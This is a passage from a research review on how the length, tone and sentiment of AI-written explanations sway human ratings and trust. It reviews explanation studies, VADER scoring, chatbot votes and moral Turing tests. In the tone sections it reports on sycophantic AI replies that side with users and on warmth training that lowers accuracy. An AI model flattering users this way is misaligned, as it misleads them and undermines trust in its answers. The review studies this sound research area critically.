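| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The prompt for the justification set a limit of 250 words. The prompt for the two-sided text allowed 250 words arguing for the answer and another 250 arguing against it, so this text could be twice as long. Yet the people who read it accepted fewer answers overall, 57.3% compared with 66.0% for the justification. If readers had simply trusted longer texts more, they should have accepted more answers after reading the two-sided text, so it matters whether the extra words argue for or against the answer.

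Palod and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points but left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, which could easily be chance because each group had only about 100 such judgments.

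Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, among those who saw both sides. They attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That seems right, but the figures also show that every kind of explanation in this study was associated with slightly better judgments than no explanation.

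The comparison here that comes closest to testing length is between the full trace and its summary, which had to be under 250 words. People who read the full trace accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The trace also differs from the summary in style, since it contains false starts and repeated checks that a summary leaves out.

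### Whether some lengths make errors easier to catch

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed explanations, which can persuade people of wrong answers, also help careful readers find errors. The participants were 24 professionals, and the 15 items were based on the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. A typical item asks whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. For each item, GPT-5 wrote a response of 42 to 150 words, containing a step-by-step analysis and a conclusion, and participants judged whether the response was correct. In seven of the 15 responses, the researchers had left the analysis intact but planted a wrong conclusion.

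| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: estimated chance that a participant rejected it (95% interval) | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right: estimated chance that a participant accepted it (95% interval) | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length responses would work best, and they describe the result as a potential "sweet spot". There are good reasons to doubt it. They sorted the 15 finished responses into thirds by word count rather than having GPT-5 write each response at three lengths, so the seven wrong responses were spread over three groups, a little over two per group on average. One medium-length response with an unusually obvious error could produce much of the pattern. The statistical model allows for some items being harder than others, but two or three items per group are too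 few for that adjustment to help much.

The planted errors were also unusual because each conclusion contradicted the analysis. Some participants found errors just by noticing this, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When an LLM makes its own mistake, its explanation will often support the mistake, so there may be no contradiction to notice. It is therefore worrying that participants accepted most of the wrong conclusions in the short and long responses, even though the evidence against each one was right above it.

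### A psychological test of padding

Well before LLMs existed, psychologists showed that people rated explanations of psychological findings more highly when the explanations mentioned the brain, even if the neuroscience was irrelevant. But the versions with neuroscience were also longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) set out to separate the effect of length from that of neuroscience.

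Weisberg and colleagues had 204 students and 177 online workers rate explanations of four findings, including that babies can do simple arithmetic. The scale ran from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Each explanation had a good version and a bad one that merely restated the finding. Each also came with or without irrelevant neuroscience, and in a long or a short form. To lengthen the explanations that had no neuroscience, the researchers added wording about psychology that explained nothing.

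| Comparison | Higher mean | Lower mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 (good) | −0.13 (circular) | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 (with) | 0.11 (without) | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 (long) | 0.12 (short) | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently, and quality mattered about three times as much as either. This is direct evidence for a small length halo in people's ratings of explanations. The difference of 0.22 is about an eighth of a standard deviation, which would give a correlation of only about 0.06 between length and a single person's rating. The film recommendation study implied about 0.15 to 0.2 for a single rater. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and ranges of length, but a halo of this size would explain well under half of the correlation in the film study.

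Even this small effect was close to zero for two of the four findings. Women rated the long explanations 0.41 points higher than the short ones, while men rated them 0.06 points lower, and Weisberg and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also describe an earlier experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not, although both made the explanations longer.

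Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which readers found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative, even when the information was the same. A review gives reasons for a judgment, so this is close to a test of padded explanations, but people reading reviews may be looking for thoroughness in particular.

Later research has cast some doubt on the influence of irrelevant science. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, call the neuroscience effect controversial and note that several studies found little or no effect. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found that students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the superfluous neuroscience. Wilson, Lonergan and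 colleagues (2025) tested a related effect, in which jargon from a more basic science (such as chemistry in an explanation of biology) makes an explanation more satisfying, and could not reproduce it in three preregistered experiments. These studies are mainly about jargon, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on one experiment about length with four findings.

### Why length might persuade

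Padding might work because length is often a reasonable cue to knowledge. A person who can explain something at length usually knows more about it than one who can't, so a reader who can't check the content may sensibly give length some weight. Length is a much less useful cue with an LLM, which can write just as much in support of a wrong answer.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues on reliance shows that readers can rate justifications of wrong answers as highly as justifications of right ones. They had ChatGPT explain both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions, in one paragraph of at most 180 words. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean was 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the response had no explanation, the means were 2.58 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones.

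However, length alone doesn't easily explain some of the other results. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the raw reasoning traces were probably the longest texts, but participants called them helpful least often. The two-sided texts could be longer than the one-sided ones, but they got less agreement. If readers use length as a cue, how they use it depends on what the text says.

People may also respond to the form of a reason. A placebic reason has the grammar of a reason but contains no information, as in "We recommend *The Salt Road* because it is a film we recommend." *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz as evidence that people prefer longer explanations. It also cites other research in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the thing explained. If people respond to form, most of the gain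 should come from having any reason at all, and further words should add little.

The AI experiments partly fit this. Kim and colleagues found a very large rise in ratings between no explanation and one paragraph. Steyvers and colleagues found stronger evidence for an effect of going from a bare statement to a short explanation, which added only 15 to 25 words, than of going from a short explanation to a long one, which added 40 to 81. But each step made the text roughly three or four times as long, so a reader who responds to percentage increases in length might show much the same pattern.

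Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading the content. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers were inconsistent in this way. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of about 430 million. Kim and colleagues did not assign the inconsistencies at random, and three examples are few, but we would not expect this result if people responded only to whether an explanation looked like a reason.

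People may also count arguments. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, whom Steyvers and colleagues cite, argue that readers who care little about an issue are swayed by the number of arguments, while readers who care more attend to their quality. This fits the news experiment, where three points changed more minds than one sentence. It also fits the two-sided texts if readers subtract the arguments against an answer from those for it.

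The AI experiments therefore best match the idea that people count arguments, but none of them separates counting from ordinary reasoning. Someone who reads three points and finds them convincing will act like someone who merely noticed that there were three. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing one strong argument with three weak ones, or by raising the stakes, since Petty and Cacioppo's account implies that the number of arguments should then matter less. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment, and people who read the justifications still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. But this doesn't test that prediction, because everyone in the study received the same incentive and most participants could not have solved the problems however hard they tried.

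A padded condition would be easy to add to any of these experiments. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, could have padded GPT-3.5's 34-word explanations to 115 words without adding a reason, then compared them with the short and the ordinary long explanations, as with the three *Salt Road* texts.

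## Sentiment and tone in ratings

Readers might prefer the padded *Salt Road* explanation for its friendly tone rather than its length. To test this, researchers need a sentiment score, a number or label for how positive or negative a text's wording is.

Published correlations between the sentiment of LLM-written explanations and people's ratings of them are hard to find. In the film study, for example, Wardatzky and colleagues compared ratings with word count and reading ease, but not with sentiment. Most of the evidence on tone concerns other kinds of text, or people's decisions rather than their ratings. Some of it also uses sentiment scores that measure more than tone.

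### How VADER scores a text

VADER is a popular tool for scoring sentiment that consists of a word list and a few rules. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it for social media posts. Ten people rated each candidate word, emoticon or abbreviation from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 items on which the raters broadly agreed. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

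The rules then adjust these values for context. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact amounts for the version in NLTK, a free library of language software:

- "Very" or "extremely" moves the next word's value 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
- Capital letters move it 0.733 further from zero.
- "Not" and similar words multiply it by −0.74.
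- "But" halves the values of the words before it and increases those after it by half.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

VADER adds up the adjusted values to get a total, *x*, and converts it into a compound score between −1 and 1:

compound score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

In "The book was good", only "good" is on the list, so *x* is 1.9. The score is 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15), or 0.44, which matches the output in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. Changing "good" to "kind of good" lowers *x* to 1.607 and the score to 0.38.

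A sentence that scores 0.44 is positive under Hutto and Gilbert's threshold of 0.05, but neutral under the threshold of 0.5 that vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives as typical. Researchers who report only the share of positive explanations therefore need to state their threshold.

VADER's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about the same as a single human rater's. But explanations use different vocabulary from tweets. When Sherburn (2016) asked other NLTK users about longer texts in *Using NLTK's VADER for paragraphs (not single sentences)*, Ewan Klein, who had worked on NLTK's version of VADER, replied that he had tried it on public comments about a planning proposal and "the results weren't great". He recalled that VADER scored "I object strongly" as slightly positive, presumably because its word list counts "strongly" as positive and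 has no entry for "object".

### Subject, verdict and manner

Even when VADER works as intended, its score for an explanation combines the subject matter, the verdict and the writing style. Each of the last three sentences below changes one of these. The scores follow from the values and rules above.

| Sentence | What changed | Total (*x*) | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book was good. | – | 1.9 | 0.44 |
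| The book was horrible. | Verdict | −2.5 | −0.54 |
| The book was good!!! | Manner | 2.776 | 0.58 |
| The book about a horrible winter was good. | Subject | −0.6 | −0.15 |

A sentence can clearly recommend a book and still get a negative sentiment score because it mentions a horrible winter. Explanations of film recommendations have the same problem, since a cheerful recommendation of a crime drama may have to mention a murder.

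Sentiment can be linked to ratings through an explanation's subject and verdict, as well as its manner of writing, which is what people usually mean by tone. For example, people may like comedies more than war films, or like being told that they are right.

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) provides good evidence that an explanation's sentiment follows the grade it explains. Kundu and Barbosa had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama 2 grade students' essays and explain the grades. One set had 1,783 essays about the usefulness of computers, graded from 1 to 6, and the other had 1,569 stories about patience, graded from 0 to 15. For each explanation, they counted the sentences and tokens, and computed VADER's compound sentiment score for the whole text and for its most positive sentence.

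The table shows the Pearson correlations between these measures and the essays' grades. Pearson correlations run from −1 to 1, like Spearman's ρ, but use the actual values instead of their ranks. Nobody rated the explanations, so these correlations are not evidence that readers prefer long or positive explanations.

| Explanations by | Essay topic | Grades by | Sentences | Tokens | Sentiment (whole text) | Sentiment (most positive sentence) |
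|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Computers | ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT | Computers | Human | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT | Patience | ChatGPT | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | Patience | Human | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 | Computers | Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | Computers | Human | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | Patience | Llama 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
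| Llama 2 | Patience | Human | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The human figures are for the first of two graders, and the second grader's were nearly the same.

A low grade naturally gets a negative explanation, since it is hard to justify a 1 out of 6 without mentioning faults. The weaker correlations between sentiment and human grades fit this account. If sentiment were related to the human grade only through the model's grade, their correlation would be roughly the correlation between sentiment and the model's grade multiplied by the correlation between the model's grade and the human's. For Llama 2 on the computer essays, that product is 0.54 × 0.59, or 0.32, and the actual correlation is 0.30. For ChatGPT, it is 0.33 × 0.23, or 0.08, and the actual correlation is 0.06.

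ChatGPT's explanations were harsher than Llama 2's on the computer essays, with average sentiment scores of about −0.25 and 0.78 respectively. But ChatGPT also gave much lower grades, 1.90 on average compared with 3.62, so the difference in sentiment may come mostly from the lower grades. Kundu and Barbosa take ChatGPT's lower correlations as a sign that its explanations were harsh, but correlations can't show that, because subtracting the same amount from every sentiment score would leave them unchanged.

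Llama 2's explanations were not always so positive either. On the stories about patience, their sentiment averaged about −0.40, and the model's mean grade was only 2.66 out of 15. The lower grades probably explain much of the change, although a story about patience may also involve some frustration, and the grading instructions were different.

Sentiment can also differ when the grade doesn't. On the computer essays, 65 of ChatGPT's explanations mentioned spelling mistakes without calling them "several" or "numerous". Those essays had an average grade of 1.91, the same as the 1,546 essays whose explanations did not mention spelling, but their explanations had an average sentiment of −0.43, compared with −0.21 for the others. Students would probably find it useful to hear about the mistakes, so if they rated explanations like these and rewarded useful detail, they could seem to prefer a negative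 tone.

Students could seem to prefer positive explanations because of their grades. Those with low grades might rate the explanations poorly because they were annoyed about the grade, and their explanations would also be the most negative. The grade would then be a confounder, and making the explanations more cheerful would not improve the ratings.

### Why longer texts get more extreme scores

In the essay study, higher grades also came with longer explanations, which makes it harder to separate length from sentiment. VADER's formula adds to the problem because it sums the sentiment scores of the words without dividing by the number of words. If every sentence in an explanation contains one word as positive as "good", each new sentence adds 1.9 to the total, and the final score rises even though the tone stays the same.

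Researchers can avoid this by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores. vaderSentiment includes a demonstration of splitting longer texts into sentences. But averaging has the opposite problem, because neutral sentences pull the result towards zero.

| Number of sentences | All positive: whole text | All positive: average | Only the first positive: whole text | Only the first positive: average |
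|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Klein wrote in the NLTK discussion that several neutral sentences will outweigh one very negative sentence. That is true of an average and of VADER's separate proportions of positive, neutral and negative text, but not of the compound score for a whole text, because neutral words add zero to the total. Kundu and Barbosa also used the score of the most positive sentence, which an added sentence can raise but never lower.

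Negative texts become more extreme in the same way. Sherburn tested a paragraph of short complaints about a film, most of which repeated that it was bad, and got a score of −0.9921. That score corresponds to a total of about −31, about the same as twelve uses of "horrible".

The correlation between length and sentiment depends on the collection of explanations. Longer texts will tend to get higher compound sentiment scores when the explanations are mostly positive, such as reasons to watch a film, and lower scores when they are mostly negative, such as reasons for failing grades. In an even mixture, the two tendencies could cancel out, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that length and sentiment are unrelated.

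Some of the rules also give odd results on long texts. When NLTK's version scores a whole text at once, a single "but" in the second sentence increases the value of every later word by half, however many paragraphs follow. The same code uses the context of a word's first appearance for every repeat, so it counts both uses of "good" as positive in "The acting is good. The plot is not good" and gives a score of 0.70.

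So a correlation between sentiment and ratings may be a length effect in disguise, or the reverse. A partial correlation, which estimates the link between two variables with a third held equal, is a simple way to check. For sentiment (*S*) and rating (*R*) with length (*L*) held equal, it is

(*r*<sub>SR</sub> − *r*<sub>LR</sub> × *r*<sub>SL</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>LR</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>SL</sub>²))

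where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. Suppose length correlates with ratings at 0.458, as in the film study, and imagine that sentiment correlates with ratings at 0.30 and with length at 0.50. With length held equal, the correlation between sentiment and ratings falls from 0.30 to 0.09. With sentiment held equal, the correlation between length and ratings falls only from 0.458 to 0.37.

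Length may look more important than tone in predicting ratings partly because it is measured more accurately. A word count is exact, while a VADER score is a rough measure of tone. When two correlated variables are used together to predict ratings, the estimated effect of the one with less measurement error tends to include some of the other's effect.

### Tone in chatbot votes

An LLM can also label tone directly, without adding up word values. In 2025, Arena, which runs a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, published an analysis that used this method. The votes were on chatbot replies in general, not on explanations specifically.

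Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to put each chatbot's replies into one of five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". Arena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and the positivity of the content, and to judge only style, word choice and emotional expression. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic, excited or highly encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

Arena's Gemini labels are a more deliberate attempt than VADER's scores to isolate how a reply is written, but the reply's verdict can still affect its label. The prompt defined "negative" partly as "mildly critical", and a reply may be critical simply because the user's plan is bad. Arena's post also reports no comparison of Gemini's labels with human labels.

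Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat both, 54% and 65% of the time respectively. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Arena suggests that the very negative winners were often answers to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted an insult and would have been disappointed by a polite refusal.

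Very positive and very negative responses both get more votes than neutral ones, so a single correlation between positivity and votes would miss the pattern. The same pattern may not hold for explanations. People chat with bots for entertainment, but someone reading the reasons for a loan refusal probably doesn't want enthusiasm or insults.

Arena cautions that its analysis is observational and that positive replies may simply be better. Both replies in a vote answer the same user, so differences in subject matter can't explain much of the result. But an enthusiastic model may also be more capable or write more, so differences between models can account for much of it. Arena doesn't adjust the win rates for length, although it includes length in the regression for its rankings. A reply that declines to help may also sound dismissive, and users may vote against it because they got no help.

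A positive tone may not indicate a better answer. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a friendlier manner can make answers less accurate. The study compares this to how people often soften difficult truths or tell white lies to avoid conflict. If models do the same, raters who prefer warm replies could sometimes favour the less accurate answer.

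### Experiments on tone and persuasion

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) is the most direct experiment on the tone of explanations. It varied the tone of LLM-written explanations for film recommendations, opinions on an issue and predictions of whether an offender would commit another crime. The effect of tone on people's decisions varied among the three tasks, and older participants were more susceptible to it. Highly extroverted participants' perceptions of the system did not always match their decisions, so ratings alone might have misrepresented how tone affected them.

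Some participants said changing the tone could make an explanation clearer, while others worried about manipulation or said an inappropriate tone would reduce their trust. We shouldn't expect the same correlation between tone and ratings for every kind of explanation.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues (2026) changed the wording much more drastically. They showed 320 people facts about a student or a worker, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a class or the worker earned more than $108,000 a year. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw one that was either neutral, persuasive or in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". One propaganda-style explanation described a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

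Marusich and colleagues compared the texts before looking at the decisions. Average word counts were similar across the three styles, so length is unlikely to explain any differences between them. They also applied several sentiment and persuasion measures, including VADER, and concluded that the prompts had changed how persuasive the wording was, as intended.

Average sentiment is a weak check here because the study had about as many "pass" verdicts as "fail" verdicts. Propaganda should be more positive than a neutral explanation when it supports a pass and more negative when it supports a fail, so the two shifts could largely cancel out in the average. Comparing the styles separately for each verdict would avoid this.

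The explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's decisions (F = 0.91, p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was slightly less clear for persuasive explanations, and the propaganda seemed to have less effect than either, perhaps because participants found it too absurd to believe. They also took longer to decide after reading it. Marusich and colleagues had instead predicted that people would follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive.

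This suggests that having an explanation matters more than having a forceful one. But participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the AI regardless of its tone. Most users get no such feedback. The main results also concern decisions, and readers might follow two explanations equally often while liking one much more.

In ordinary use, changing the style of a text often changes its length too. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Pauli and colleagues in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths, and limiting the length could make the texts less persuasive. Researchers testing the effect of tone therefore need to check word counts even if their prompts don't mention length.

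The verdict in an AI reply can affect ratings even when researchers control the reply's style. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, which often contains reasons but is not an explanation in the narrow sense. They gave 804 people a story about a conflict, told from the point of view of someone most online commenters had judged to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that took that person's side or agreed with the commenters, in either a human-like or a machine-like style.

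Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9% higher, both in the first experiment and in a second one where 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The effects of the supportive replies held for both writing styles, so people seem to have been rewarding the verdict rather than the style. The supportive replies got higher ratings even though they were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which a good adviser would probably do.

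*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) separates the verdict from the tone even more directly. In its experiment on trust, a chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own, and was either complimentary or neutral. The same design would suit explanations. For example, researchers could write a warm and a neutral explanation for both a high grade and a low one, keep all four the same length, and ask students to rate them.

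For moral advice, there is some weaker evidence that people connect friendliness with moral ability. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23, for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Respondents imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT about a moral dilemma, then gave their views of such chatbots. Those who considered chatbots more likeable also tended to consider them more capable of telling right from wrong. With other perceptions held equal, a difference of one standard deviation in likeability went with a difference of 0.21 in perceived morality, and the same difference in perceived intelligence went with a difference of 0.20.

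Liew and colleagues suggest that a friendly manner may create a halo effect that makes the advice seem morally sound. That is plausible, but their survey can't establish it, because they did not vary the tone of any advice or have anyone rate a piece of advice. The same people also answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who generally likes chatbots could have given high marks on everything. To find out whether warm wording makes moral reasoning seem better, researchers would have to show people moral explanations that differ in warmth but have the same verdict and length.

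## Moral explanations matched for length and style

Researchers can also test whether people prefer a model's reasons or only its style by making the texts more alike before anyone rates them, a method called matching. They limit the length of the model's texts, rewrite them, or have the model imitate a human writer, then check whether people still prefer them. Unlike a statistical adjustment made after the ratings are collected, matching changes what the raters read.

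### Students against GPT-4

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 286 US adults compare ten pairs of short texts about why an act was or was not wrong. A student wrote one text in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other, but participants did not know this at first. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

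In an introductory philosophy course, 68 undergraduates explained "in a few sentences" why each act was or was not wrong. Two raters checked that each explanation had at least 150 characters, answered the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also scored how far they agreed with it and how good they thought it was, and the researchers used the highest-ranked texts. The researchers kept GPT-4's first answer to each question, so the selection should have favoured the students.

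GPT-4's answers were originally much longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues told it to answer as directly as possible and use at most 600 characters, including spaces. Its answers then averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, so GPT-4 still wrote 25% more. The researchers did not shorten its answers further because they wanted to keep them close to how it naturally responds. They varied the line spacing to make the difference in length less visible, corrected the grammar in both sets, and removed phrases such as "In my opinion".

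GPT-4's longest answer was 467 characters, well below the cap. The students' texts ranged from 192 to 560 characters, so the student's text was longer in at least one pair. Because the data are public, someone could check whether people's preference for GPT-4 was weaker in pairs where the student wrote as much or more, although ten pairs would give only a rough answer.

For each of ten qualities, participants chose one of the two texts or said they had no preference. The table shows how many more times, out of ten, the average participant chose GPT-4's text than the student's.

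| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agreed with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

All of these leads except the last were statistically significant. There was no significant difference in how biased or emotional the texts seemed.

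A length halo could explain part of this. In Weisberg and colleagues' experiment on padded explanations, longer versions scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher. An effect of that size here would lead people to choose the longer text about 53.5% of the time, a lead of about 0.7 choices out of ten. That is more than half of GPT-4's lead on "being a better person" but about a quarter of its lead on intelligence. This estimate is very rough because the two studies used different texts with different gaps in length, and people may notice length more when they see two texts side by side.

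GPT-4 didn't score higher on compassion, which also counts against the idea that people simply gave the longer text higher marks for everything. But this doesn't show that they were rewarding better reasoning, because formal wording could make a text seem more intelligent without making it seem kinder.

The two texts about the robbery show how hard it is to separate wording from reasoning. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and acted "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 wrote that he violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". Both condemn the robbery for what it does to the victim and for the robber's motive. The right to autonomy could be an additional reason, or just a more impressive name for the harm the student described.

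After the comparisons, Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a chatbot had written one text in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. About 80% were right more than half the time. When asked how the two texts seemed to differ, 70.28% of participants selected response length, and the same share selected word choice. Fewer selected how emotional the texts were (58%), how rational they were (48%) or the variety of reasons they gave (40%).

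Most participants said they had noticed a difference in length, despite the cap and the line spacing. However, they said so only after learning about the chatbot, which gave them a reason to look for such clues. Before that, only seven had guessed that any of the texts came from a non-human source. Participants may also have noticed that one text was longer without rating it higher for that reason.

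### The reply about style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the original study, appeared in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, in November 2025. Its abstract describes the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues but not what the reply changed, measured or found. From the title and abstract alone, we can tell which explanation the reply favours but not how good its evidence is.

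The original results are compatible with that explanation. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate, because people use word choice to infer what a text means and therefore how good it is. They recommend repeating the test with texts closer in length, or with illustrations instead of text.

Another result from Aharoni and colleagues seems to support reasoning, rather than style, as the explanation for GPT-4's lead. On a scale where the largest possible lead was 5, GPT-4's median lead was 0.90 for harmful acts and 0.40 for breaches of convention. If people only liked its style, one might expect similar leads for both. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its judgments of the harmful acts more impartially and with more nuance. But style could also explain the difference, because people may think formal language suits a robbery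 better than a breach of convention such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, one of the cases used.

To show that style drives the preference, an experiment would have to change the style and keep the reasons.

### Model answers rewritten to look human

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, came closer to doing this. They collected answers to 60 dilemmas from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Each answer had a yes-or-no decision and a written justification. Another 230 people judged whether a human or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the justification. Garcia and colleagues averaged the two agreement responses into one score.

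Participants showed no overall preference for human answers, but the results depended on the type of dilemma. They agreed more with human answers to questions with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Agreement did not differ significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. For personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar, participants agreed more with the AI's answers. When the two models were analysed separately, only davinci-003's advantage was significant.

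That advantage may have come from the decisions rather than the justifications. Participants may have preferred answers against harming one person to save others, however the model justified them. In the personal dilemmas, davinci-003 was less willing than people were to approve of such harm. Participants also tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives" and "save", which are common in arguments for sacrificing someone.

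To reduce differences in style, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters and occasionally make spelling mistakes. Each prompt also included three human justifications for it to imitate. GPT-3.5 made too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected some of them. The rewritten texts did not differ significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos.

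People found it harder to identify the rewritten texts as AI-generated and no longer showed a significant preference for either source in personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues infer from this that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

It isn't clear that the rewriting removed a preference for davinci-002's answers, because the preference wasn't significant for the original answers either. The significant result comes from a test of all three sets of answers together, including davinci-003's, for which the preference was clearest. A better test would directly compare people's agreement with the original and rewritten versions of davinci-002's answers.

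Within each set, Garcia and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a justification and people's agreement with it. The abstract lists length among the cues that influenced agreement, but the detailed results do not support this. The lack of a significant link counts against a strong length halo, but agreement differs from a rating of quality, because someone can agree with a badly written justification and half of the agreement score depends on the decision alone.

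Shortening a justification doesn't always remove its reasons. One of davinci-002's answers, about killing a son to save the rest of the family, has about 330 characters. It argues that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to make such a decision, then restates the question as a conclusion. An invented 92-character version keeps both reasons: "Killing your son is wrong. Every life has value, and nobody should have to make that choice." Other justifications might lose more, especially because the prompt told GPT-3.5 to avoid abstract concepts, which include moral principles. Garcia and colleagues report checking length and typos, but not whether the reasons remained.

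Rewriting can also change who people think wrote a text. Participants in this study knew that some of the answers came from an AI, and they agreed more with answers they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them. If that belief raised agreement, making the AI's answers look more human should have made people agree with them more. The study found no sign of this in the personal dilemmas. The loss of polish or reasons in the rewritten answers may have cancelled out the effect, or people may have tended to attribute answers they already disagreed with to the AI.

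### Imitating a columnist

Another way to match style is to have the model imitate the human writer. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, did this with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers on moral problems. The texts they compared were advice supported by reasons, not explanations in the narrow sense.

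The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example and told it to write three or four paragraphs in the first person. They then adjusted the prompt until GPT-4's answers were similar to his in length and paragraphing, without judging the quality of the answers. Across 20 dilemmas, Appiah's replies averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323.

Some participants rated the usefulness of a single reply from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. None of them knew who had written each reply.

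| Participants | Mean rating: Appiah | Mean rating: GPT-4 | Votes for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

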